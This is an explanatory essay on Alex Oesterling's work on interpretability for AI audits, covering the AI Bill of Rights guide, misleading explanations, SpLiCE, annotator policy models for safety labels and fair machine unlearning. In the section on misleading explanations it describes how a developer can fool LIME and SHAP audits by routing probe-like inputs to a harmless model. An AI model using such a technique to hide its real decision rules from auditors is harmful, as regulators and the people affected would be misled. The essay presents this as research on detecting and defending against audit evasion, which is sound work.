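# Alex Oesterling's case for interpretability as a tool for auditing and regulating AI

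## The 2024 guide to the AI Bill of Rights and what it claims for explanations

Alex Oesterling is a machine learning researcher at Harvard University. He and his co-authors, who regularly include Flavio Calmon and Himabindu Lakkaraju, turn duties found in AI rules (explain a decision, do not discriminate, delete a person's data on request) into quantities that a developer can compute and an outsider can check. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists Harvard as his affiliation but notes that he did the work at Apple.

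The idea behind these papers is that interpretability can help with audits. An audit is a structured check of an AI system against stated requirements, done by its developer or an outsider. Interpretability covers methods that explain, in terms people can understand, what a model represents or why it gave an output. If a rule requires a lender to give reasons for refusing a loan, for example, someone has to get those reasons out of a model that may consist of millions of numbers, and someone else has to be able to tell whether they are the real reasons.

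Oesterling argues most broadly for using interpretability to audit and regulate AI in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a July 2024 guide for practitioners (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024). The guide is a working paper, open to feedback, that surveys existing research and reports no experiments of its own. Its claims are therefore only as good as the studies it cites, two of which are especially important.

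### The Blueprint's five principles

The guide follows the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper now in the Biden White House archive. The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, including systems used in credit, hiring, criminal justice and health care. It is not binding, and its disclaimer states that it is not US government policy.

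Under the five principles of the AI Bill of Rights, people should have systems that are safe and work as intended, protection from discrimination by algorithms, and a say over how others use their data. They should also know when an automated system is in use and why it produced its outcome, and be able to reach a human instead where appropriate.

Oesterling and colleagues saw that methods exist for most of these principles, but that the practitioners who would have to apply them find the technical papers hard to read. So for each principle they summarize the methods, list what a developer should report, and name what research cannot yet do.

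| Principle | Methods | What to report | What research cannot yet do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Consulting affected people during design; training on deliberately distorted inputs; internal tests and outside audits | Who the system could affect and how they took part; where the data came from; test results before and during use | Automate the gathering of good data; stop models presenting falsehoods as fact; detect generated content |
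| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Choosing a fairness measure, then correcting the data, the training or the outputs | Sensitive attributes in use; fairness scores; the groups that any correction should protect | Settle how much accuracy to give up for fairness; choose between equally accurate models that treat the same person differently |
| Data privacy | Collecting less; adding statistical noise; machine unlearning | Kinds of data held; measured privacy leakage; whether unlearning is exact or approximate | Add noise to large models without losing accuracy; guarantee unlearning in most deep networks |
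| Notice and explanation | Models simple enough to read; explanations built afterwards | How the developer produced the explanation, and how valid and how sensitive it is | Guarantee that an explanation matches the model; state its uncertainty; make it useful to lay readers |
| Human alternatives and fallback | A human operator on request; systems that hand over uncertain cases | When users can ask for a person; the operators' training | Predict how the offer of a human changes people's use of the system |

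The row on discrimination shows that a short principle can be interpreted in more than one way. Group fairness means treating demographic groups alike on a chosen measure, and the choice of measure can decide the result. In the guide's example, a company fills four managerial posts from an applicant pool divided evenly among four age groups. Hiring one person from each group satisfies demographic parity, which compares selection rates. But if half of the qualified applicants belong to a single age group, equality of opportunity, which compares outcomes among the qualified, requires that group to get two of the four posts. An auditor told only to "check for discrimination" could therefore pass or fail the same company, depending on the measure used.

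Deleting someone's record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and retraining the model after every deletion request may cost too much. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain data, without full retraining.

### Two ways to explain a model

The Blueprint calls for explanations that are "technically valid, meaningful and useful" and that match the level of risk, but it prescribes no method for producing them. Oesterling and colleagues divide the available methods into two families.

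In the first, the developer builds a model that people can read. A linear or logistic regression gives each input feature a coefficient, which a reader can take as the feature's importance. A reader can also follow a shallow decision tree or a short list of rules by hand, from the applicant's details to the decision. These models are their own explanations, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does.

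The second family serves models that nobody can read, such as deep neural networks or large collections of decision trees. A post hoc explanation is one that somebody builds afterwards for such a model, usually by approximating it with something simpler. The approximation may cover the whole model or only its behaviour around a single case. Two widely used tools of the single-case kind are LIME and SHAP, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, set out how both work. Take an applicant x. Generate many altered copies x′ of that applicant, run the black box f on each, and fit a simple linear model g to the answers. The fit minimizes

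Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² · π(x′) + Ω(g)

where π gives more weight to copies that resemble the applicant and Ω penalizes complicated explanations. The coefficients of g become the importance scores. LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, while SHAP derives them from game theory.

Importance scores show what drove a decision. A counterfactual explanation is closer to advice, since it describes what would have to change to get a different decision. For example, a rejected applicant would qualify for the loan with an additional $10,000 of income.

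The counterfactual is also much easier to check. An auditor can raise the income by $10,000, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. Oesterling and colleagues also want developers to report how sensitive such advice is, for instance that only an increase of $10,000 to $15,000 secures approval. Importance scores have no such test, because there is no known correct answer about which features drove a given prediction. Researchers instead test them indirectly, by altering the features that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes.

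Both families were developed for models that output a score or a category. For models that generate text and images, the guide lists newer approaches. Data attribution traces an output back to the training examples that influenced it. Mechanistic interpretability ties a model's behaviours to particular neurons, circuits or layers. Concept-based explanations use human concepts such as "swimwear" in place of pixels. Oesterling's own method, SpLiCE, is of this kind. It rewrites an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text, as a short weighted list of words. In chain-of-thought, a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. Oesterling and his co-authors doubted in 2024 that such text reflects what happens inside the model, since it may only imitate explanations from the training data. In their 2026 paper on annotators, Oesterling and colleagues still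 call its faithfulness (how closely it matches what actually drives the output) "questionable".

The guide claims fairly modest benefits for explanations. People who know why a system turned them down can contest the decision, and a counterfactual can show them how to get a better one. An explanation that highlights a model's biases can help people prevent discrimination. A doctor can check the reasoning behind an automated screening result before relying on it.

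However, the guide acknowledges three problems with explanations. Many only approximate the real reason for an output. The methods seldom report how far off the approximation may be, so a reader cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. Even a faithful explanation may be useless. For example, if it marks every pixel of an X-ray as relevant, the patient learns nothing. The guide cites user studies in which explanations proved misleading, unhelpful or even harmful, and recommends testing them on users before full deployment.

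### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can be wrong because of unintentional approximation error, but an auditor also has to consider a developer who wants it to be wrong. Slack and colleagues constructed a scenario in which a company wants to deploy a biased model for decisions such as bail or credit. Regulators can query the model and apply LIME or SHAP to it, but cannot inspect its internals.

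The attack exploits the altered copies that explanation tools generate. Randomly changing a real person's data tends to produce a record that does not look real, and an ordinary classifier can learn to tell such records from true ones. The company therefore uses a classifier to send inputs that look real to its biased model f and inputs that look like altered copies to a harmless model ψ. LIME and SHAP learn mostly from the copies, so they end up describing ψ.

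Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets: criminal records of defendants in Florida, crime statistics for American communities, and German loan applications. They made the hidden models as biased as possible by basing decisions on race alone or gender alone. They reported that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag the sensitive attribute as important. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), but auditors face the same problem with any method that probes a model with inputs its owner can recognize.

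Requiring fidelity, meaning that the explanation and the model give the same answer in nearly all cases, is a natural safeguard but not a sufficient one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Suppose two features always have the same value, but one is acceptable to use and the other is prohibited. The model approves whenever the prohibited feature is zero or more, while the explanation attributes approval to the acceptable feature being zero or more. The two agree on every case, but the explanation is wrong about which feature the model uses, which is what an auditor wants to know. Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, but a postcode can carry a lot of information about race.

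They then tested how such explanations affect people. They recruited 47 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions and asked which features a model should and should not use. The students objected most clearly to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Using records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers built a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. They also built three explanations of the model, each with a fidelity above 97%.

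In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the actual rules, 9.1% said yes, compared with 70% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender, and 88% of those who saw one that also included the two wanted features. All 41 had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

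This study is the source of the guide's statement that explanations, even incorrect or misleading ones, can increase trust "by a factor of almost 10". That wording is too broad, because no group judged the model without an explanation. Trust was almost ten times higher among people who saw a flattering substitute for the model's rules than among people who saw the real ones. Only 10% trusted the model after seeing the third explanation, which mentioned race and gender alongside the wanted features, so merely having an explanation did not raise trust. The groups also had only about ten people each, and 9.1% is one person in eleven. An effect this large is probably real despite the small groups, but the exact multiple is not reliable.

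The six remaining students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. One of the six trusted the model. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result suggests that an auditor should choose the questions and treat an explanation the audited company has picked as weak evidence.

### Whether to use a black box at all

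Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes instead of building interpretable models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. She offers examples from criminal justice, health care and computer vision where an interpretable model might replace a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case. It adds that the field developed around tasks where a single error does little harm, such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

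Oesterling and colleagues reply in the guide that simple models "may not be as accurate" as complex ones, and one paragraph later they write that simple models "are not as accurate". The evidence better supports the first wording. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the existence of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious, partly because there is no objective measure of interpretability. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), simple models can match complex ones where the underlying relationships are simple or well understood, but the gap may widen for high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, notes that systematic comparisons are still scarce.

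Recent measurements on tabular data show readable models performing almost as well as opaque ones. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a model whose every prediction is a visible weighted average of training labels reached 82.88% accuracy across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart. It is only partly readable, since the method replaces just the final stage of a large neural model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a somewhat larger gap in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model scored 0.900. The paper still favours the black box with added explanations, because the explanations preserved most of what the model had learned.

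That last finding shows that explanations lose little when somebody produces them in good faith, but Slack and colleagues studied a company acting in bad faith, so it does not answer Rudin on audits. Lending and bail models mostly use tabular data, where losing one or two points of accuracy seems acceptable in exchange for a model that an auditor can read directly. Developers should have to show otherwise. For free text and images, the loss is probably larger, and the case for post hoc explanation is stronger.

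### Where the principles collide

Even a perfectly faithful explanation has drawbacks, because the five principles conflict with one another. Oesterling and colleagues devote a section to these conflicts. Explanations reveal how a model makes decisions, and an attacker can use them to reconstruct the model and recover information about the people in its training data. Deleting data can also invalidate explanations. If a bank tells an applicant to earn $10,000 more and then removes other customers' data from its model, the advice may no longer hold when the applicant comes back.

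Fairness and privacy conflict when a developer has to collect data on race to compare outcomes by race. They conflict again when people ask to have their data deleted. If the requests come mostly from one group, the model may treat that group worse after the deletion, a problem Oesterling addressed in his work on fair unlearning. Fairness can also conflict with interpretability, because making a model fairer often means making it more complex, and forcing it into simple rules can push it towards relying on sensitive attributes. Explanations may even weaken the right to a human alternative, because people who trust a system more are less likely to ask for a person.

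To address all of this, the guide recommends that developers test how their systems perform on each principle and publish the shortcomings, so that people can decide whether to use the system, opt out or ask for a human. This helps, but it does not settle how much privacy to give up for a fairness check, and an applicant with only one available lender can do little with a list of trade-offs.

Disclosure of this kind only works if reports are comparable, so the guide calls for a standard format. A report would state the type of model, the nature of its training data, the intended uses and users, and the outcomes those users should expect. It would include results on several sets of test data, with fairness and privacy scores as well as accuracy, and the provider would keep it up to date for as long as the system runs. Templates already exist in model cards, which document models, in datasheets,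 which document datasets, and in SMACTR, a framework for internal audits. For explanations, the provider would have to name the method and report how valid the results are. The work of Slack and colleagues suggests that a provider's own claim of validity is weak evidence, and the guide asks for external audits to verify internal tests. The guide also says that adoption of a standard will take regulation and enforcement.

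## Explaining models and safety labels in words: SpLiCE and annotator policy models

Oesterling helped develop two methods that give explanations in ordinary words for images and free text, where readable models are hardest to build. SpLiCE describes what a model represents about an image. Annotator policy models describe how a person or a language model decides that a text is unsafe, which matters to auditors because developers train and test their systems on such decisions.

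### From an embedding to a list of words

SpLiCE works on CLIP, a widely used model that turns both images and text into embeddings. CLIP was trained on captioned images to bring each image's embedding close to its caption's, so a photo of a dog and the word "dog" get similar embeddings. This lets CLIP classify images without training on the specific task, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares a photo with phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest. But each embedding is a list of about 512 numbers, and a person cannot tell what any of them means.

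Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, translate those numbers into words. They assume that an image's CLIP embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings of the words that describe it. To test this, they placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and tried to rebuild the combined image's embedding from the embeddings of the two originals. The best mixture weighted the originals nearly equally, as the assumption predicts, but its cosine similarity to the real embedding was only about 0.76, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. The same test on captions gave 0.88, so CLIP is roughly additive, but less so for images.

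The method starts with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, the dataset of captioned images used to train most versions of CLIP. The researchers left out captions marked "not safe for work" and dropped near-duplicates.

Next they had to close a gap. Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, so two unrelated images resemble each other more than an image resembles a text. The researchers subtract the average image embedding from every image and the average word embedding from every word, then rescale everything to length one. After that, SpLiCE looks for the weights w that solve

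min over w ≥ 0 of ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the centred embedding of the image and C holds the centred embeddings of all 15,000 vocabulary entries. The first term measures how far the weighted sum of words lies from the image. The second is a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights, and λ sets its strength. A word enters the list only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so nearly all weights are exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues set λ so that 5 to 20 words remained, because earlier studies found that people cope best with explanations of fewer than 32 concepts.

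Weights cannot be negative because a negative amount of a concept seldom means anything. For example, "tiger" has no opposite, though "night" may be the opposite of "day". CLIP also does not encode antonyms as negatives of each other. Before centring, their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.72.

### What the word lists reveal

Adding up the lists for all the images in a class gives a profile of that class. Bhalla and colleagues did this for CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photos in 100 classes. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then checked the photos by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

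SpLiCE can help an auditor decide where to look, but that manual check is essential because a word list reflects biases in CLIP as well as the data. In another collection, ImageNet, "doll" was the seventh most common concept for the class "kimono", although every photo showed a real person. The bias in that case came from CLIP or the captions it was trained on.

In the second test, the researchers used CelebA, a dataset of photos of celebrities' faces, and deleted any weight on "glasses" or "eyewear" from the word lists. Zero-shot accuracy at telling whether a person wore glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The same deletion was less precise when they trained a simple classifier on the word lists, with accuracy falling from 0.88 to 0.59 on glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 on gender.

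This is better evidence than a plausible-looking list because it shows that the classifier's answers depended on those words. Deleting words can also improve a model. In a dataset where most land birds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water, a classifier recognized only 48% of the waterbirds photographed on land. Removing "bamboo", "forest" and similar words raised that to 60%. Both results are for a classifier that uses the word lists in place of CLIP's own embeddings. A system running on the original embeddings could still use information the lists miss.

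In a user study reported in an appendix, participants saw twenty ImageNet photos that the models had classified correctly. Each photo came with two lists of the six most important concepts, produced by two of the three methods compared (SpLiCE and two earlier concept-based methods). Participants rated SpLiCE significantly higher for relevance to the image and for informativeness, but its advantage in relevance to the model's prediction, the most important measure for an audit, was not significant. Even a significant advantage on that measure would have shown only that the explanations looked right to people, and the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment also trusted explanations that were wrong.

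### Why a missing word proves little

The short lists preserve most of CLIP's accuracy. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy was 0.66 on a set of scene photos, compared with CLIP's 0.67, and matched CLIP's 0.96 on a set of ten simple object classes. On a third set, it dropped from 0.92 to 0.83. But an embedding rebuilt from the words was often no closer to the original than one rebuilt from a vocabulary of random directions.

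Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP also encodes non-semantic "noise", which words cannot and need not capture. That probably explains part of what the words miss, but not all of it. On ImageNet, which has many animal species, accuracy rose significantly when the researchers added the class names to the vocabulary, so some of the missing content was meaningful but the vocabulary had no words for it.

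So an auditor who searches the lists for a sensitive concept and finds nothing has learned little. The word may be missing from the vocabulary, which consists of terms common in web captions and inherits their biases. The concept may be present but too weak to outweigh the penalty set by λ. Or another word may have replaced it. Bhalla and colleagues noticed that the lists consist mostly of nouns, and suggest that "lemon" can replace both "yellow" and "fruit".

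Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, encountered the problem of substitution when they applied SpLiCE to text. They compared the word lists for prompts before and after a computer tuned them to improve CLIP's accuracy. On average, only 1.6 of the original top ten words remained in the top ten. For a class of satellite images showing cropland, "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops". Because related words can replace one another with almost no loss of fit, the researchers could not tell how much of the change came from the tuning and how much from instability in the method. They also needed about 450 words to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98, which they concede is not a concise explanation.

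A developer can avoid much of this by building the classifier on the word list, which Bhalla and colleagues recommend where full transparency matters. The classifier's decisions then depend only on the listed words, although "lemon" may still carry more than its literal meaning. As noted above, this lowers accuracy by a negligible amount on some tasks and by nine points on another.

### Learning the dictionary instead

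Later researchers have mostly criticized SpLiCE's fixed vocabulary. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead learn the concepts from the embeddings and name them afterwards. They find the main directions in which the embeddings vary, then rotate those directions so that each image depends strongly on only a few. With comparable numbers of concepts, their reconstructions were much closer to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's.

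They also prove that if the fixed vocabulary misses the true concepts by at least δ, the reconstruction error is at least δ times a number that reflects how strongly the weakest true concept appears in the data. The theorem is correct but probably explains little about SpLiCE. It allows any combination of words, with any weights, and 15,000 words almost certainly span a space of 512 dimensions, which makes δ zero. SpLiCE's poor fit more likely comes from using so few words at a time. Allowing negative weights improved the fit only marginally in Bhalla and colleagues' tests.

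Learned concepts have their own drawback, because someone has to work out what they mean. Zhao and colleagues picked one at random, and the descriptions that matched it best mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. A reader might guess that the concept is long thin objects, but it would be hard to base a finding of discrimination on that guess.

Sparse autoencoders, the best-known way to learn a dictionary, are small neural networks that describe each input using only some of a large set of learned features. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) reached a cosine similarity of 0.99 on CLIP with about 80% of the features switched off. Their smallest dictionary had 4,096 features, so roughly 800 were still active for a typical image. They named just over 120 concepts in all.

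Learned dictionaries are also unstable. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that small changes in training settings can produce very different features with similar reconstruction error. The quality of those features is also hard to measure. One of their own scores, for how well a dictionary covers human-labelled concepts, was 0.65 for an untrained autoencoder and 0.25 for a trained one, so they advise against relying on any single score.

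For an auditor, a short list in plain words seems more useful than a nearly perfect reconstruction with hundreds of unnamed parts, as long as nobody assumes the list is complete. It may eventually be possible to improve both readability and accuracy. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) criticize SpLiCE for fitting each image separately and for trying to reconstruct image embeddings exactly from text embeddings, which have a different geometry. Their method keeps a vocabulary of words but learns to rotate it towards the images, and it mainly aims to preserve the similarities between images. *VASAE* (2026) describes a related compromise for language models, in which the dictionary can adapt during training but stays anchored to words. It reconstructs about as well as an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

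Oesterling has also worked on learned dictionaries. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) train features to stay active across neighbouring words, so that they track a text's topic more than its grammar. Using these features on a set of human safety ratings, they found that longer replies were more often rejected, because raters often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one.

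### The rules behind a safety label

A model trained on such ratings can learn the raters' quirks along with their standards. If a developer reports that 95% of a model's replies are safe, an auditor should ask what the people or models who judged them meant by "safe". In their 2026 paper, Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances from the BeaverTails dataset. Every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples.

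Asking annotators for their reasons takes time, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. An annotator policy model (APM) requires only their labels. It is a small, readable model that uses the concepts in a text to predict how one annotator will label it.

To build the list of concepts, the researchers asked GPT-4o to pick out every safety-relevant word and phrase in BeaverTails. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. A separate embedding model then marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. The marks show that a text mentions a weapon, for example, but not whether the mention is harmful. Since the marks are the same for all annotators, any difference between two APMs should come from how the annotators judged the texts.

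The researchers fit two kinds of model to these marks:

- Non-negative logistic regression gives each concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough. For GPT-4o, "weaponry" had the largest weight on BeaverTails, followed by "substances".
- OR-of-ANDs rules predict "unsafe" if any one rule applies. GPT-4o's rules included "weaponry" on its own, and "substances" together with "drug consumption methods".

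Both treat a text as safe by default, and no concept can count in its favour. This prevents silly rules such as "safe because it mentions food", but it also means an APM cannot represent an annotator who excuses dangerous content because of a disclaimer.

Because all APMs use the same concepts, anyone can compare two annotators by listing the concepts or rules that appear in only one of their models. The researchers tested this on two artificial annotators, both versions of GPT-4o, instructing "Alice" to treat weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat drugs as safe. The concepts unique to Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons. This was a necessary but easy test, since the annotators differed greatly on the two main topics of the data.

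### How well the models match their annotators

The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of APMs as over 80%. The detailed results are more mixed. They cover BeaverTails and a second dataset, WildGuardMix:

| Annotator | BeaverTails, regression | BeaverTails, rules | WildGuardMix, regression | WildGuardMix, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
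| Qwen2 7B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Labels supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

With regression, accuracy exceeds 80% for three of the five language models on BeaverTails, but for none on WildGuardMix with either method. Accuracy also hides the errors that matter most here, which are missed unsafe texts. On WildGuardMix, the rules caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the language models had labeled unsafe, so their APMs leave out much of what these models treat as unsafe.

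To check faithfulness, the researchers took texts that an annotator had labelled unsafe and had GPT-4o edit them just enough to change the APM's prediction. If the APM had found the annotator's real reasons, the annotator should change its label too. The two agreed on a majority of the edited texts, but some edits were poor tests. In a few cases, GPT-4o left the dangerous content alone and added a note calling it fictional. In another, it turned instructions for shipping a bomb into instructions for shipping a gift. Almost any annotator would label the gift version safe, so that edit reveals little about a particular annotator's policy.

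### Three reasons why raters disagree

The researchers then studied human raters using the DICES dataset, which contains 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. The same 123 people rated every conversation, and the dataset also includes labels from safety experts. Many of the users were trying to provoke the chatbot, but raters were asked to judge only its reply. Oesterling and colleagues wrote a new set of concepts for this data, including some for the chatbot's behaviour, such as changing the subject. They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels and distinguished three sources of disagreement.

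Some raters had misunderstood the task. Their rules fired when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot answered safely, which suggests that the raters were judging the whole conversation. Such operational failures call for clearer instructions and better quality control.

Others had found gaps in the policy. They marked a reply as unsafe if the chatbot dodged a harmful remark instead of rejecting it, or if it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these replies safe, but the policy was unclear on both. The policy needs rewriting in these cases, and retraining the raters would only hide the problem.

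The third source is a difference in values. The researchers fitted APMs to the majority view within each demographic group and found rules that differed between groups. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject, Millennial raters tended to see the reply as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough that could pass for medical advice, while those with less education did not. Each example comes from a single conversation, so these examples are more useful for showing how the method works than for describing the groups.

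To test the rules more broadly, the researchers took all the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and counted how many could be explained only by the first group's unique rules. Those rules often explained the disagreement, though less so for white raters, whose unique rules were often another way of describing what both groups agreed on.

The usual way to settle disagreements is a majority vote, which erases them. Most groups had rules for conversations that they considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding those rules to the majority's APM, so that it flags whatever any group considers harmful. But adding rules can only make an APM stricter, so each added group would make it flag more harmless replies. Whether covering more groups' concerns is worth those extra false alarms is a policy decision.

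APMs show what annotators disagree about but not why, and the researchers don't claim that age, race or education causes anyone's judgements. They also warn against using group results to predict what an individual will think. They acknowledge that an ambiguous policy is hard to separate from a difference in values, because clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values it will follow. For example, a rater who objects to a chatbot dodging a racist remark may have understood the instructions and disagreed with them.

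## Turning deletion and fair representation into measurable requirements

An auditor may also need to know whether a developer has removed someone's data from a model, or whether an image search shows a fair mix of people. Oesterling has worked on both problems. The resulting methods provide measurements that an audit can report alongside explanations, though neither is an interpretability method.

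### The right to erasure

*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organization to erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, these include when the organization no longer needs the data, when it processed the data unlawfully, and when the person has withdrawn consent and no other lawful basis remains.

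Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, take this right to cover trained models as well as databases. Machine learning researchers often read Article 17 that way, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that its application to models is still debated.

If the right to deletion applies to models, the surest way to comply is to retrain from scratch without the person's data. But a developer could receive thousands of requests, and retraining may cost too much even if the developer handles them in batches. Unlearning methods instead make a small correction to the existing model.

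### Why fairness makes deletion harder

Earlier unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees assume that the training objective is a sum with one term per person. Deleting someone then means removing one term and adjusting the model. A fairness penalty breaks this assumption if it compares people across groups. If one group has 500 members, a person in the other group may appear in up to 500 comparisons, and deleting that person means removing all of them.

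The Oesterling team aim for equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the reliable applicants in group A and 70% of those in group B. It also approves 20% of the applicants in group A who would default, and 10% of those in group B. The equalized-odds gap is the average of the two differences:

½ (|0.80 − 0.70| + |0.20 − 0.10|) = 0.10

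To keep this gap small, the researchers train a logistic regression to minimize

average logistic loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + γ · [ (1/(nₐn_b)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yᵢ = yⱼ)(xᵢ·θ − xⱼ·θ) ]²

Here θ holds the model's weights, and x·θ is the score it gives a person with features x. The first term penalizes wrong predictions and the second penalizes large weights. The third adds up the differences in score between each person i in group A and each person j in group B with the same true outcome y. The group sizes are nₐ and n_b, and γ sets how much fairness counts.

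This penalty only roughly approximates equalized odds. It compares scores instead of decisions, and it adds up the differences before squaring them. If group A scored higher among reliable applicants but lower among those who would default, the differences could cancel, leaving a small penalty despite a large gap. An auditor should therefore ask for the measured gap and not accept the use of a fairness penalty as proof.

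### One step in place of retraining

The researchers first rewrite the squared sum as a single long sum over sets of four people, two from each group. This shows exactly which terms disappear when someone leaves. They then update the weights once:

θ_new = θ_old + H⁻¹Δ

Training reaches the minimum of the original objective, where the slope is zero. Removing the deleted person changes the objective, so its slope at the old weights is no longer zero. Δ is the correction that cancels the new slope, and H describes how the objective curves. Together they give a Newton step, which moves the weights to where the new minimum would be if the objective were exactly quadratic. The objective is not quite quadratic, so a small error remains.

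Noise hides that error. During the original training, the developer adds a random term b·θ to the objective, with b drawn from a normal distribution, so that training could have produced many slightly different models. The guarantee is that, for any set S of possible models,

Pr(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1, for example, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other, apart from the small allowance δ, which the researchers set at 0.0001. A smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. The noise also has to be there from the start, so a developer can't add this guarantee to a model already in use.

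A second theorem concerns fairness. The unlearned and retrained models can disagree only about people who fall between their two decision boundaries. If s is the largest share of the space of possible applicants that can lie there, then

gap(unlearned) ≤ gap(retrained) + c·s

where c measures how tightly real people cluster in that space. As the dataset grows, s shrinks towards zero. The theorem does not promise a small gap, only one close to what retraining would have given. It also assumes that c is finite, which strictly fails when many people share identical answers to a few categorical questions, as they often do in tabular data. The experiments are therefore better evidence on fairness than the theorem.

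### What the tests found

The researchers tested the method on three datasets, with race as the sensitive attribute. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, Adult is used to predict income, and the High School Longitudinal Study (HSLS) surveys students and their parents. The researchers deleted up to 20% of the training data at random, then repeated the test with deletions only from the majority group, and again with deletions only from the minority group, up to 10% of the data. The last case matters because members of a minority may ask for deletion if a model serves them badly, which could make it serve the remaining members even worse.

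In all three settings, the method closely tracked full retraining with the fairness penalty and had smaller equalized-odds gaps than the earlier unlearning methods. The match with retraining is the more important result, since the earlier methods worked on models trained without a fairness penalty and were likely to have larger gaps. That match became less precise as deletions increased, and on Adult the results varied widely once the researchers had removed 10% of the data from a minority that made up only about 10% to begin with.

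Fairness reduced accuracy only slightly. After 20% random deletion, the method was 64.2% accurate on COMPAS, compared with 65.4% for the closest earlier method. The figures were 71.3% and 72.4% on HSLS, and 81.9% and 81.7% on Adult.

Unlearning was 2 to 20 times faster than retraining, but these models were so small that the saving hardly matters. For a 5% deletion on the Adult dataset, retraining took 37 seconds and unlearning took 9. The researchers relied on their theorem to show that the data's influence was gone and did not test for it separately. An outside auditor would have to check that the developer had met the theorem's assumptions and added the noise.

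### Deletion from large models

The guarantee applies to linear models and mostly does not cover large neural networks, where speed matters far more. According to earlier work by Guo and colleagues, it can extend to a linear final layer on top of a neural network if the developer trained the network with differential privacy, which means adding enough noise that no single record has much effect.

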